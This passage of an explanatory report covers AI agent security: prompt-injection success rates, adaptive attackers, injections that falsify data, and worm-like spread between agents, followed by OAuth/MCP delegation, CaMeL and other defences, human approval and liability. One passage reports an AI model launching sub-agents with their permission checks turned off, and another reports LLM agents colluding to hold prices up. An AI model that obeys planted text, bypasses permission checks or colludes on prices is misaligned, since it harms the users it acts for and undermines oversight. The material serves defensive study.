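*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 models from 2025. An attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action. In nearly all scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to hide what had happened. In one scenario, a user asked for urgent emails, and a successful attack made the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and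 leave it out of the summary.

In all, 8,648 attack attempts succeeded, or about 3.2%. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models weren't reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Attacks also succeeded more often against agents that called tools (4.8%) than against coding agents (2.5%).

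The participants had advantages that real attackers usually lack, since they could read the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But each attack had only one turn, so the results don't cover attackers who adapt to the agent's replies.

Newer models do better on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built from such competitions. Anthropic published these figures in September 2026 for the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds:

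| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result after 15 attempts, at 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. These rates depend heavily on which attacks are used. The Decoder had earlier reported 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts. Gray Swan has since added new scenarios and attacks, which probably explains most of the increase to 4.8%.

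OpenAI tests its models with an automated attacker. In August 2026, about 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. In a direct attack, the user tries to override the developer's instructions. Attacks hidden in emails, web pages or tool results succeeded far more often, between 2.9% and 3.8% on average for the three GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI and Anthropic used different attacks, so readers can't use their figures to rank the companies.

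An attack that works on only 0.1% of agents is still useful to an attacker who can send the same email to many of them. If 100,000 agents read the email, about 100 will follow its instructions.

### What persistence does

If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. In an older test of Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close, but 99% for a hundred, evidently because attacks succeed quickly in some situations and fail even after many attempts in others.

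Attackers can also learn from their failures. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each one. Against Claude Fable 5.1, 57% of its attempts succeeded, and it succeeded at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. A filter that inspects tool results reduced the success rate to 13%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios. The filter would therefore stop most single attacks but do little against someone who can keep trying. Anthropic regards this as a stress test because real attackers risk detection with each attempt and normally can't train on their exact target.

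The attacks in that test succeeded only on requests handled by an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's system passes a request to that model when a safety filter flags it as possibly helping with hacking, as happened with about 64% of the requests. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and never followed the planted text. A safeguard against one kind of misuse therefore sent requests to a model that was easier to mislead. Developers who switch to a cheaper or older model partway through a task could create the same problem.

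The Decoder reported that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios where agents used a web browser. In Anthropic's later tests, attacks originally developed against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 7 of 110 scenarios with the product's safeguards off and in none with its strongest safeguards on. The perfect score came from the model and the safeguards together, so a developer who connects the same model to a browser without those safeguards shouldn't expect it.

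### Attacks that look like ordinary data

Planted text may be harder to resist when it changes a fact or the details of a task than when it asks for an obviously unrelated action. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested language models on industrial documents, with tasks such as procurement, customs classification and quality control. Text planted in the documents succeeded in 65% of 3,000 trials, and in 63% of the procurement trials. Attacks that falsified the result worked best, succeeding 74% of the time in procurement and 97% of the time in predictive maintenance (deciding when a machine needs repair).

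For the hotel, such an attack might make the agent report the wrong pressure rating for a pump. The agent wouldn't call an unusual tool or send data to a strange address, so a program that monitors for suspicious actions wouldn't detect the attack.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested attacks that tamper with the task itself. Without defences, the attacks succeeded in 11% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 23% with DeepSeek V3.1. They also reduced the share of tasks DeepSeek completed from 94% to 80%.

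An attack that fails to take control of an agent can still keep it from finishing its task. In *INFUSE* (2026), attackers took control of Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 8.4% of runs, compared with an average of 19.6% for all models, but its success rate on the user's task fell from 75% to 53%. The hotel's agent, for example, could refuse to follow a planted note and still fail to order the pump.

Whether an attack counts as successful depends partly on how success is defined. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) used two methods to judge the same 14,560 runs of one agent system. The rates of complete success were similar (5.6% and 5.3%), but the rate of partial compliance was 2.0% under one method and 7.3% under the other.

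### From one agent to the next

When agents write to each other, one agent's output becomes the next one's input, so text planted by an attacker can spread between them. In *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2024), Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated this with email assistants in a laboratory. The text they planted led an assistant to copy it into outgoing messages, which carried it to other assistants.

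Like a disease, such an attack keeps spreading only if each compromised agent compromises more than one other on average. If each one writes to 20 others and the text works on 10% of them, it compromises two more, and the tenth round compromises about 1,000 agents. If the text works on only 1%, each agent compromises 0.2 others on average, and the attack soon dies out. Better resistance in each model can therefore stop the spread altogether, rather than only reducing the losses in proportion.

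Similarity between models helps attacks spread. Dziemian and colleagues found one family of nearly identical attacks that succeeded in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. The 44 attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. A hotel and its supplier may therefore share a weakness even if they use different companies' models.

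Agents can also pass on too much authority when no attacker is involved. In its internal monitoring, Anthropic found very rare cases in which Claude Mythos 5.1 started other agents with their permission checks turned off in order to finish the user's task. The new agents could then have taken actions that the first agent would have had to ask permission for.

### False information and runaway prices

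Suppose the repair firm's agent guesses that P-2560 fits the hotel's boiler and passes this on without saying it is a guess. The hotel's agent saves it in the maintenance database, and a year later another agent reads it as an established fact. The Agent2Agent protocol doesn't require an agent to state how it knows something or how sure it is.

Asking a second agent may not help. If two suppliers' agents both confirm that the pump fits, the hotel will be more confident, but both agents may have relied on the same faulty compatibility list. The section on dividing tasks describes a related failure within a single team, where later agents in a pipeline turned weak evidence into a confident estimate.

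*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes an experiment in which language models rewrote news articles one after another, and the articles became less accurate as the rewriting continued. The report sorts multi-agent failures into three kinds: miscoordination, when agents with the same goal fail to work together; conflict, when their goals differ; and collusion, when they cooperate against other people's interests.

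Agents can come into conflict even when each one acts reasonably. For example, the repair firm might have 30 free appointments when 12 hotels need one each. If every hotel's agent holds three appointments while it waits for a supplier, the first ten hotels will take all 30 and the last two will find none. If the agents respond by holding even more next time, the shortage will get worse.

A well-known case from 2011 shows how fast such a loop can grow, even with very simple programs. Two booksellers on Amazon were offering the same book about flies. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first. Each full round therefore multiplied the price by

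0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

Starting from $100, the price passes $23 million in a little over 50 rounds. The biologist Michael Eisen, who worked out the two programs' pricing rules, saw the book's price reach $23,698,655.93. Both programs worked as designed, and testing either one alone would have found no fault.

### Collusion

Companies that agree to keep prices high usually break the law, and investigators look for evidence of the agreement. AI agents might keep prices high without one. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level, although their instructions didn't mention collusion. Seemingly minor changes to the wording of those instructions affected how high the prices went.

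The market was simple and the models are now old, so the results can't be used to predict the price of a pump. But the agents in the experiment never wrote to each other and only needed to see the prices their competitor had charged, so reading the messages between suppliers' agents might not be enough to detect the problem.

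## Identity, permissions and protective designs

When the supplier's server receives an order for one P-2560, it has to establish which program sent the order, whom that program acts for, and what the program may do at that moment. If the agent logs in with the manager's password, the supplier can't tell the agent from the manager, and can't block a faulty agent without locking out the hotel. The agent can also do everything the manager can. *AI Identity* (2026) describes two common shortcuts, in which the agent reuses the user's own token or holds a broad permanent key. Both make it hard to trace an action to the person or program responsible.

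### A login for the agent

OAuth is the standard behind the web pages that ask whether an app may use someone's account. The user approves limited access, and the app gets a token instead of the password. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses OAuth for servers that clients reach over the network, although a server doesn't have to require a login. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, follows one such login from the first request. For the pump, it would go like this:

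1. The hotel's client sends the order without a token. The supplier's server refuses it and names the permission it needs, `orders:create`, and a file that lists the login servers it trusts.
2. The client reads the file and looks up how to use the login server.
3. The client makes up a random secret and opens the login server's page in the manager's browser. The request contains a hash of the secret, the permission, and the address of the supplier's MCP server.
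4. The manager logs in and approves. The login server sends the browser back to the client with a one-time code.
5. The client exchanges the code and the secret for an access token. A thief who intercepts the code can't use it without the secret.
6. The client attaches the token to every request, and the supplier's server checks it each time.

Tokens come in several formats. One that programs can read might contain this:

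```json
{"iss": "https://login.parts-supplier.example",
 "sub": "harbour-manager",
 "client_id": "https://hotel.example/agent.json",
 "aud": "https://parts-supplier.example/mcp",
 "scope": "stock:read orders:create",
 "exp": 1794495600}
```

The `client_id` identifies the program and `sub` the person it acts for. The last two lines allow the program only to check stock and place orders, and only until 4 p.m. on 12 November. The `aud` field, for "audience", restricts the token to one server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a server to reject tokens meant for any other server, because otherwise a dishonest dealer could take the token it received from the hotel and use it at the supplier. For the same reason, the supplier's server can't forward the hotel's token to the warehouse system behind it and has to get its own token.

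The 400-euro limit is missing from this token because "one P-2560 for at most 400 euros" has become "may place orders". Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give a similar example in which a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the system turns this into a general permission to send mail. The mail service then checks the token correctly and still lets the agent write to Bob. A plain scope can't carry such details, but a payment mandate or an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests can.

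If the agent later has to cancel the order, the server can refuse and name the missing permission, such as `orders:cancel`. The client then asks the manager to approve that permission along with the ones it already had. For the check the next morning, the client may need a refresh token, which the login server can choose to issue and which gets the client a new access token while the manager is away. Dissanayaka points out that OAuth records consent only once, though the agent may make hundreds of calls afterwards. A valid token shows that the manager approved this kind of action, but not that he would want this particular order.

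### When a second agent acts for the first

Suppose the hotel's agent hands the purchase to a specialist buying agent. If the hotel's agent passes on its own token, the supplier can't tell the two agents apart, and the buying agent gets every permission the token carries. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), agents often hand over authority without any explicit record. For example, the hotel's agent might write "please order the pump", and the buying agent would use whatever access it already had.

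OAuth has a better method, token exchange, in which a login server issues a new token for the buying agent:

```json
{"sub": "harbour-manager",
 "act": {"sub": "buying-agent",
         "act": {"sub": "hotel-agent"}},
 "scope": "orders:create"}
```

The supplier can now see that the buying agent is acting for the manager and that the hotel's agent came before it. But under a draft at the IETF, the body that publishes the internet's technical standards, a server uses only the outermost `act` to decide what to allow, and the inner one is a record for auditors.

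Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, identify three further gaps. The token gives the final permissions but not the limits each agent set when it passed the job on, so the supplier can't check whether someone widened them. The hotel's agent leaves no signature of its own to prove that it chose the buying agent. The exchange also has no standard way to pause and ask the manager. The draft proposes a signed entry for each handover. It is an individual proposal, not a standard, and expires on 8 December 2026 unless renewed.

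Each handover between agents should also narrow the permissions. Token exchange can do this through a login server. For looser networks, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes token formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits, which let an agent add restrictions to a token without contacting the login server. Handovers are harder when the agents belong to different companies, because the company receiving the request has to verify a chain of delegation that began at another company's login server. *AI Identity* found no production-ready standard for this.

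Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives the narrowing an exact form. A set of permissions *S* consists of the resources *R* an agent may use, the actions *A* it may take, the classes of data *D* it may handle, and the combinations of actions *X* it may not perform. When an agent with permissions *S*₁ delegates to one whose role allows *S*₂, the second agent gets

(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

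The combined set keeps only the permissions that both sets contain, and every prohibition from either. Ordinary code computes this, so a misled agent can't pass on more permissions than it has.

Narrowing permissions alone doesn't enforce a limit that several agents share. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, an agent that may buy one item delegates to two others, each of which may also buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. To prevent this, an agent has to reserve the purchase in a shared record before ordering, and checking the limit and making the reservation have to happen in a single step.

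### The faults behind MCP's new login rules

An agent may deal with dozens of MCP servers, each with its own login server, so it has many chances to confuse them. Most of the login changes in the July 2026 version of MCP deal with such confusion:

| Fault | New rule | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The client sends a code from one login server to another | The client compares the issuer's name with the one it expected | Login servers may still omit their name |
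| The client uses credentials from an old login server at a new one | The client stores credentials by issuer and registers again after a change | If the hotel registered by hand, someone has to do it again |
| Login servers have to keep a record for every program that contacts them | The client identifies itself by the address of a file on its own website | Another program on the same computer can imitate a desktop client |
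| A login server mistakes a desktop program for a website and refuses it | The client states which kind it is | The rule covers only the older way of registering |

The fault in the top row is called a mix-up. Suppose the hotel's client starts to log in at a dishonest dealer, but the manager ends up approving access at the honest supplier's login server. The client treats the resulting code as the dealer's and sends it to the dealer. Under the new rule, the client records the expected issuer before it opens the browser, and stops if the issuer in the reply differs by even one character.

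*Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* (Lauber, 2026) explains why MCP chose this fix. OAuth's other remedy gives each login server a separate return address, but a client's file is fixed and can't list an address for every login server it may use. The protection is still incomplete, because the client carries on as before if a login server neither announces the feature nor includes its name. The maintainers expect to require the name in a later version.

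The client's file, called a client metadata document, gives the client's name and the addresses to which a login server may return the user. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) recommends this file for parties with no prior relationship and deprecates the older method, in which the client registers with each login server. The file shows that whoever controls `hotel.example` has described this program, but not that the program is trustworthy. Desktop programs are vulnerable because they receive the code at `localhost`, the computer's address for itself, which other programs on the same computer can also use. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore advises login servers to show an extra warning.

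Tabata (2026) observes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that none of these ideas are new to OAuth. Companies that already manage logins carefully will recognise nearly all of them.

### What a signed agent card proves

To check the signature on the repair firm's agent card, the hotel's program puts the card's text into a standard form, fetches the firm's public key, and tests the signature against both. The test fails if anyone has changed the address on the card where the hotel sends its requests. This blocks a known attack in which someone copies a trusted card and changes only that address.

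A valid signature proves that the holder of a certain key signed this exact text, but not that the key belongs to the repair firm, since a forger can sign a forged card with his own key. Ghumare therefore treats whom to trust as a separate decision, which the hotel might base on the firm's known web address or an existing contract. The signature also doesn't show that the agent can do what its card describes, or that the descriptions are safe for a model to read.

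The card doesn't determine permissions either. When a task pauses for authorisation, as with the weekend surcharge in the section on handovers, the pause doesn't grant any permission. The hotel should send any password or token directly to the agent that asked for it, because if it were passed along the chain, every agent in between could read it.

### Permissions that fit the task

A model that follows planted text can still do only what its permissions allow. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the permissions its current task needs. The hotel's agent needs to read one view of the database and order from approved suppliers, so it shouldn't have access to guest records. A sandbox can enforce such limits from outside the agent, for example by blocking network connections to any address the agent doesn't need.

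Zhou and Zhang point out that the permissions a task needs depend on the plan. The agent could identify the pump from one row of the database, or upload the whole maintenance history to an outside analysis service. The second plan might need every permission the agent requests for it and still be needlessly intrusive. They suggest that the agent look for a plan that works within its existing permissions before asking for more.

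Muruaga's software records each session and blocks combinations of actions that a developer has prohibited, such as reading confidential files and then sending email. He tested it on AgentDojo, in which agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while an attacker has planted text in the data. To simulate a model that had been completely fooled, he inserted the attacker's call himself after the agent's first legitimate call. The software reduced the rate of data theft from 75–100%, depending on the setting, to zero.

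The software also checks whether each action fits a purpose that the user declared at the start. Across Muruaga's tests, this reduced the success rate of data destruction from 38.6% to 4.0% and of manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. It also reduced completion of legitimate tasks by 8.6 points in one setting and 13.9 in another. The guarantee against dangerous combinations holds only if the developer has listed them all. The software doesn't examine the details of a call, so it would allow an order for the wrong pump from an approved supplier.

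### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025, Meta proposed a simple test for developers, the Agents Rule of Two. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- It processes text that an outsider may have written.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three properties, a person should supervise it. The list resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but its last item is broader because it includes actions such as orders and deletions. The hotel's agent has all three because it reads suppliers' pages, queries the database and places orders.

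The hotel could split the job between two sessions, one that reads the suppliers' pages without access to the database or the order tool, and another that places the order. This helps only if the sessions exchange nothing but fixed values such as a price and a stock figure, because a free-text summary could carry planted text across. The rule is a useful warning sign, but an agent that stays within its limit of two properties can still do damage, for instance if it reads outside text and can place orders.

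### CaMeL: plan first, read later

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, lets one agent do the whole job while keeping outside text away from its decisions. It uses two models. The planning model receives only the user's request and writes a program. The quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. For the pump, the program might look like this:

```python
part = database.current_part("boiler", "pump")
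page = supplier.product_page(part)
offer = quarantined_model(page, {"units": int, "price_eur": float})
if offer.units >= 1 and offer.price_eur <= 400:
    supplier.place_order(part, quantity=1)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls. The planning model never reads the supplier's page. If the page contains a planted instruction to email the guest list to someone, it may influence the quarantined model, but that model can only return two numbers, and the program has no line that sends email.

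Planted text could still change a value that the program uses. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its sources and allowed readers, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how the interpreter uses these labels. For instance, if a program took an email address from a supplier's page and tried to send a guest's details to it, the interpreter would refuse the call because the supplier isn't allowed to read those details.

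In the revised version of the 2025 paper, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84% for an agent without protection. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure than methods that filter tools or mark outside text in the prompt. It also predicts that the gap in completed tasks will narrow as models get better at planning and writing code.

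CaMeL can fail at a task because it plans before reading. If the supplier's page has a note that P-2561 has replaced P-2560, the program above has no step for handling this and will buy nothing. CaMeL also can't verify that a value is true, so a false price of 300 euros would pass the program's check.

Two successors to CaMeL from 2026 address other limits. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends the design to teams of agents. A request from another agent is hard for CaMeL to handle because it mixes instructions, which the receiving planner needs, with data that may contain planted text. Zhou and Zhang describe a solution that sends the instructions and data through separate channels, so that the data never reaches the planner. Before a plan runs, *CaMeLoT* checks it against rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. A rule could require that the agent never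 order a pump before booking a visit, or that it eventually cancel any visit for which no pump arrives.

Filters that try to recognise malicious text are still worth having, but on their own they haven't held up against determined testers.

### Asking a person

A person can catch mistakes that no rule covers, but only by reading the request. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may well have been harmless, so users weren't necessarily careless, but people who nearly always click "yes" have little reason to keep reading closely.

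Users also choose to receive fewer permission requests as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent work without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. This approach suits code better than payments because a developer can usually restore code.

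Suppose one pump job in 200 contains a harmful call. If the manager has to approve all 30 calls in every job, he will see 6,000 requests for each one he should refuse. If he has to approve only the order, he will see 200, assuming the harmful call is always the order. Zhou and Zhang likewise suggest grouping the calls that carry out one decision and asking again only when the agent needs more than the user has approved. The request should show the supplier, part and total, and what approval would let the agent do that it can't do now.

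Code also has to enforce the rule that the agent must ask for permission, because the model doesn't reliably follow instructions, as the deletion of Lemkin's database showed.

### Following a request across systems

A gateway is a program that checks an organisation's agent traffic on its way to other systems. It can add logins, block tools that aren't on a list, and record each call. The hotel's gateway can use MCP's headers to block every `place_order` call at night, but to enforce the 400-euro limit it would have to read the message itself. The gateway has no effect when an agent bypasses it, for instance through an ordinary browser.

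When something goes wrong, the hotel has to find out which system made the mistake. The July version of MCP standardises the names of the fields for a trace, a record that follows one request through several systems. The client adds an identifier to the `_meta` block of its call:

```json
{"traceparent":
  "00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01"}
```

The long middle part identifies the whole job, and the shorter part after it identifies the current step. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that monitoring software can show all the calls as one tree if the supplier's server passes the job's identifier on to its warehouse system. The hotel could then see that its agent sent the right part number and the warehouse system looked up the wrong one.

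This works only if every company records its steps and shares them. Ghumare writes that developers complain about gaps where a request passes from the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) to MCP, because each layer keeps its own records. He recommends labelling the records with A2A's task and context identifiers from the start. A trace is also weak evidence in a dispute, since each company writes its own part. Kang and Diponegoro note that A2A's tracing extension links related records but doesn't show whether anyone has altered them.

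### Official standards work

In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance announced a working group on agents, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. The group has three aims: a secure way for users to give agents instructions, a way for services to recognise an agent acting for a logged-in user, and rules for purchases within the user's limits (FIDO Alliance, 2026). A separate group, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is working on payments.

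NIST, the US standards agency, began an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. That month, its cybersecurity centre also proposed a project to show how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. A March draft at the IETF (IETF, 2026) also relies on established standards to identify the agent and authorise its actions, and it keeps the user's identity available for both the authorisation decision and the audit record. All these efforts start from logins and permissions that companies already use, which should make adoption easier. Chains of agents that cross company boundaries are harder to handle, because the existing standards have the gaps there that Liu and colleagues describe.

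### Who pays for an agent's mistake

If the agent buys the wrong pump, the hotel probably still has a contract with the supplier. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, recognises contracts formed by two automated programs even if no person knew of the deal. The act dates from 1999, long before programs could take instructions in ordinary language and misinterpret them.

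Courts have also held companies responsible for what their software tells customers. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt after the chatbot on its website misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling covers false information given by a company to its customer, so it doesn't settle who is responsible when a customer's own agent makes the mistake.

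It is less clear when one side can cancel a deal because of an obvious error. Under contract law, this depends on whether the side that benefited knew of the mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 Singapore case, trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The court looked at what the programmer had known when he wrote the program, reasoning that such a program only does what its programmer has set it to do. A language model's choices are much harder to trace to what a developer knew, so courts may need another test.

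The hotel might then try to recover its loss from the agent's developer, the company behind the model, or a supplier whose page misled the agent. Whether it can depends largely on their contracts, which often limit what a customer can claim. New European rules on defective products apply from 9 December 2026 and explicitly cover software, but they compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, so they wouldn't compensate a business for a pump that doesn't fit. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI.

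Tokens, mandates and traces can help show what the manager approved and which system departed from it. They don't determine who should pay if every system worked as designed and the model misread the page.
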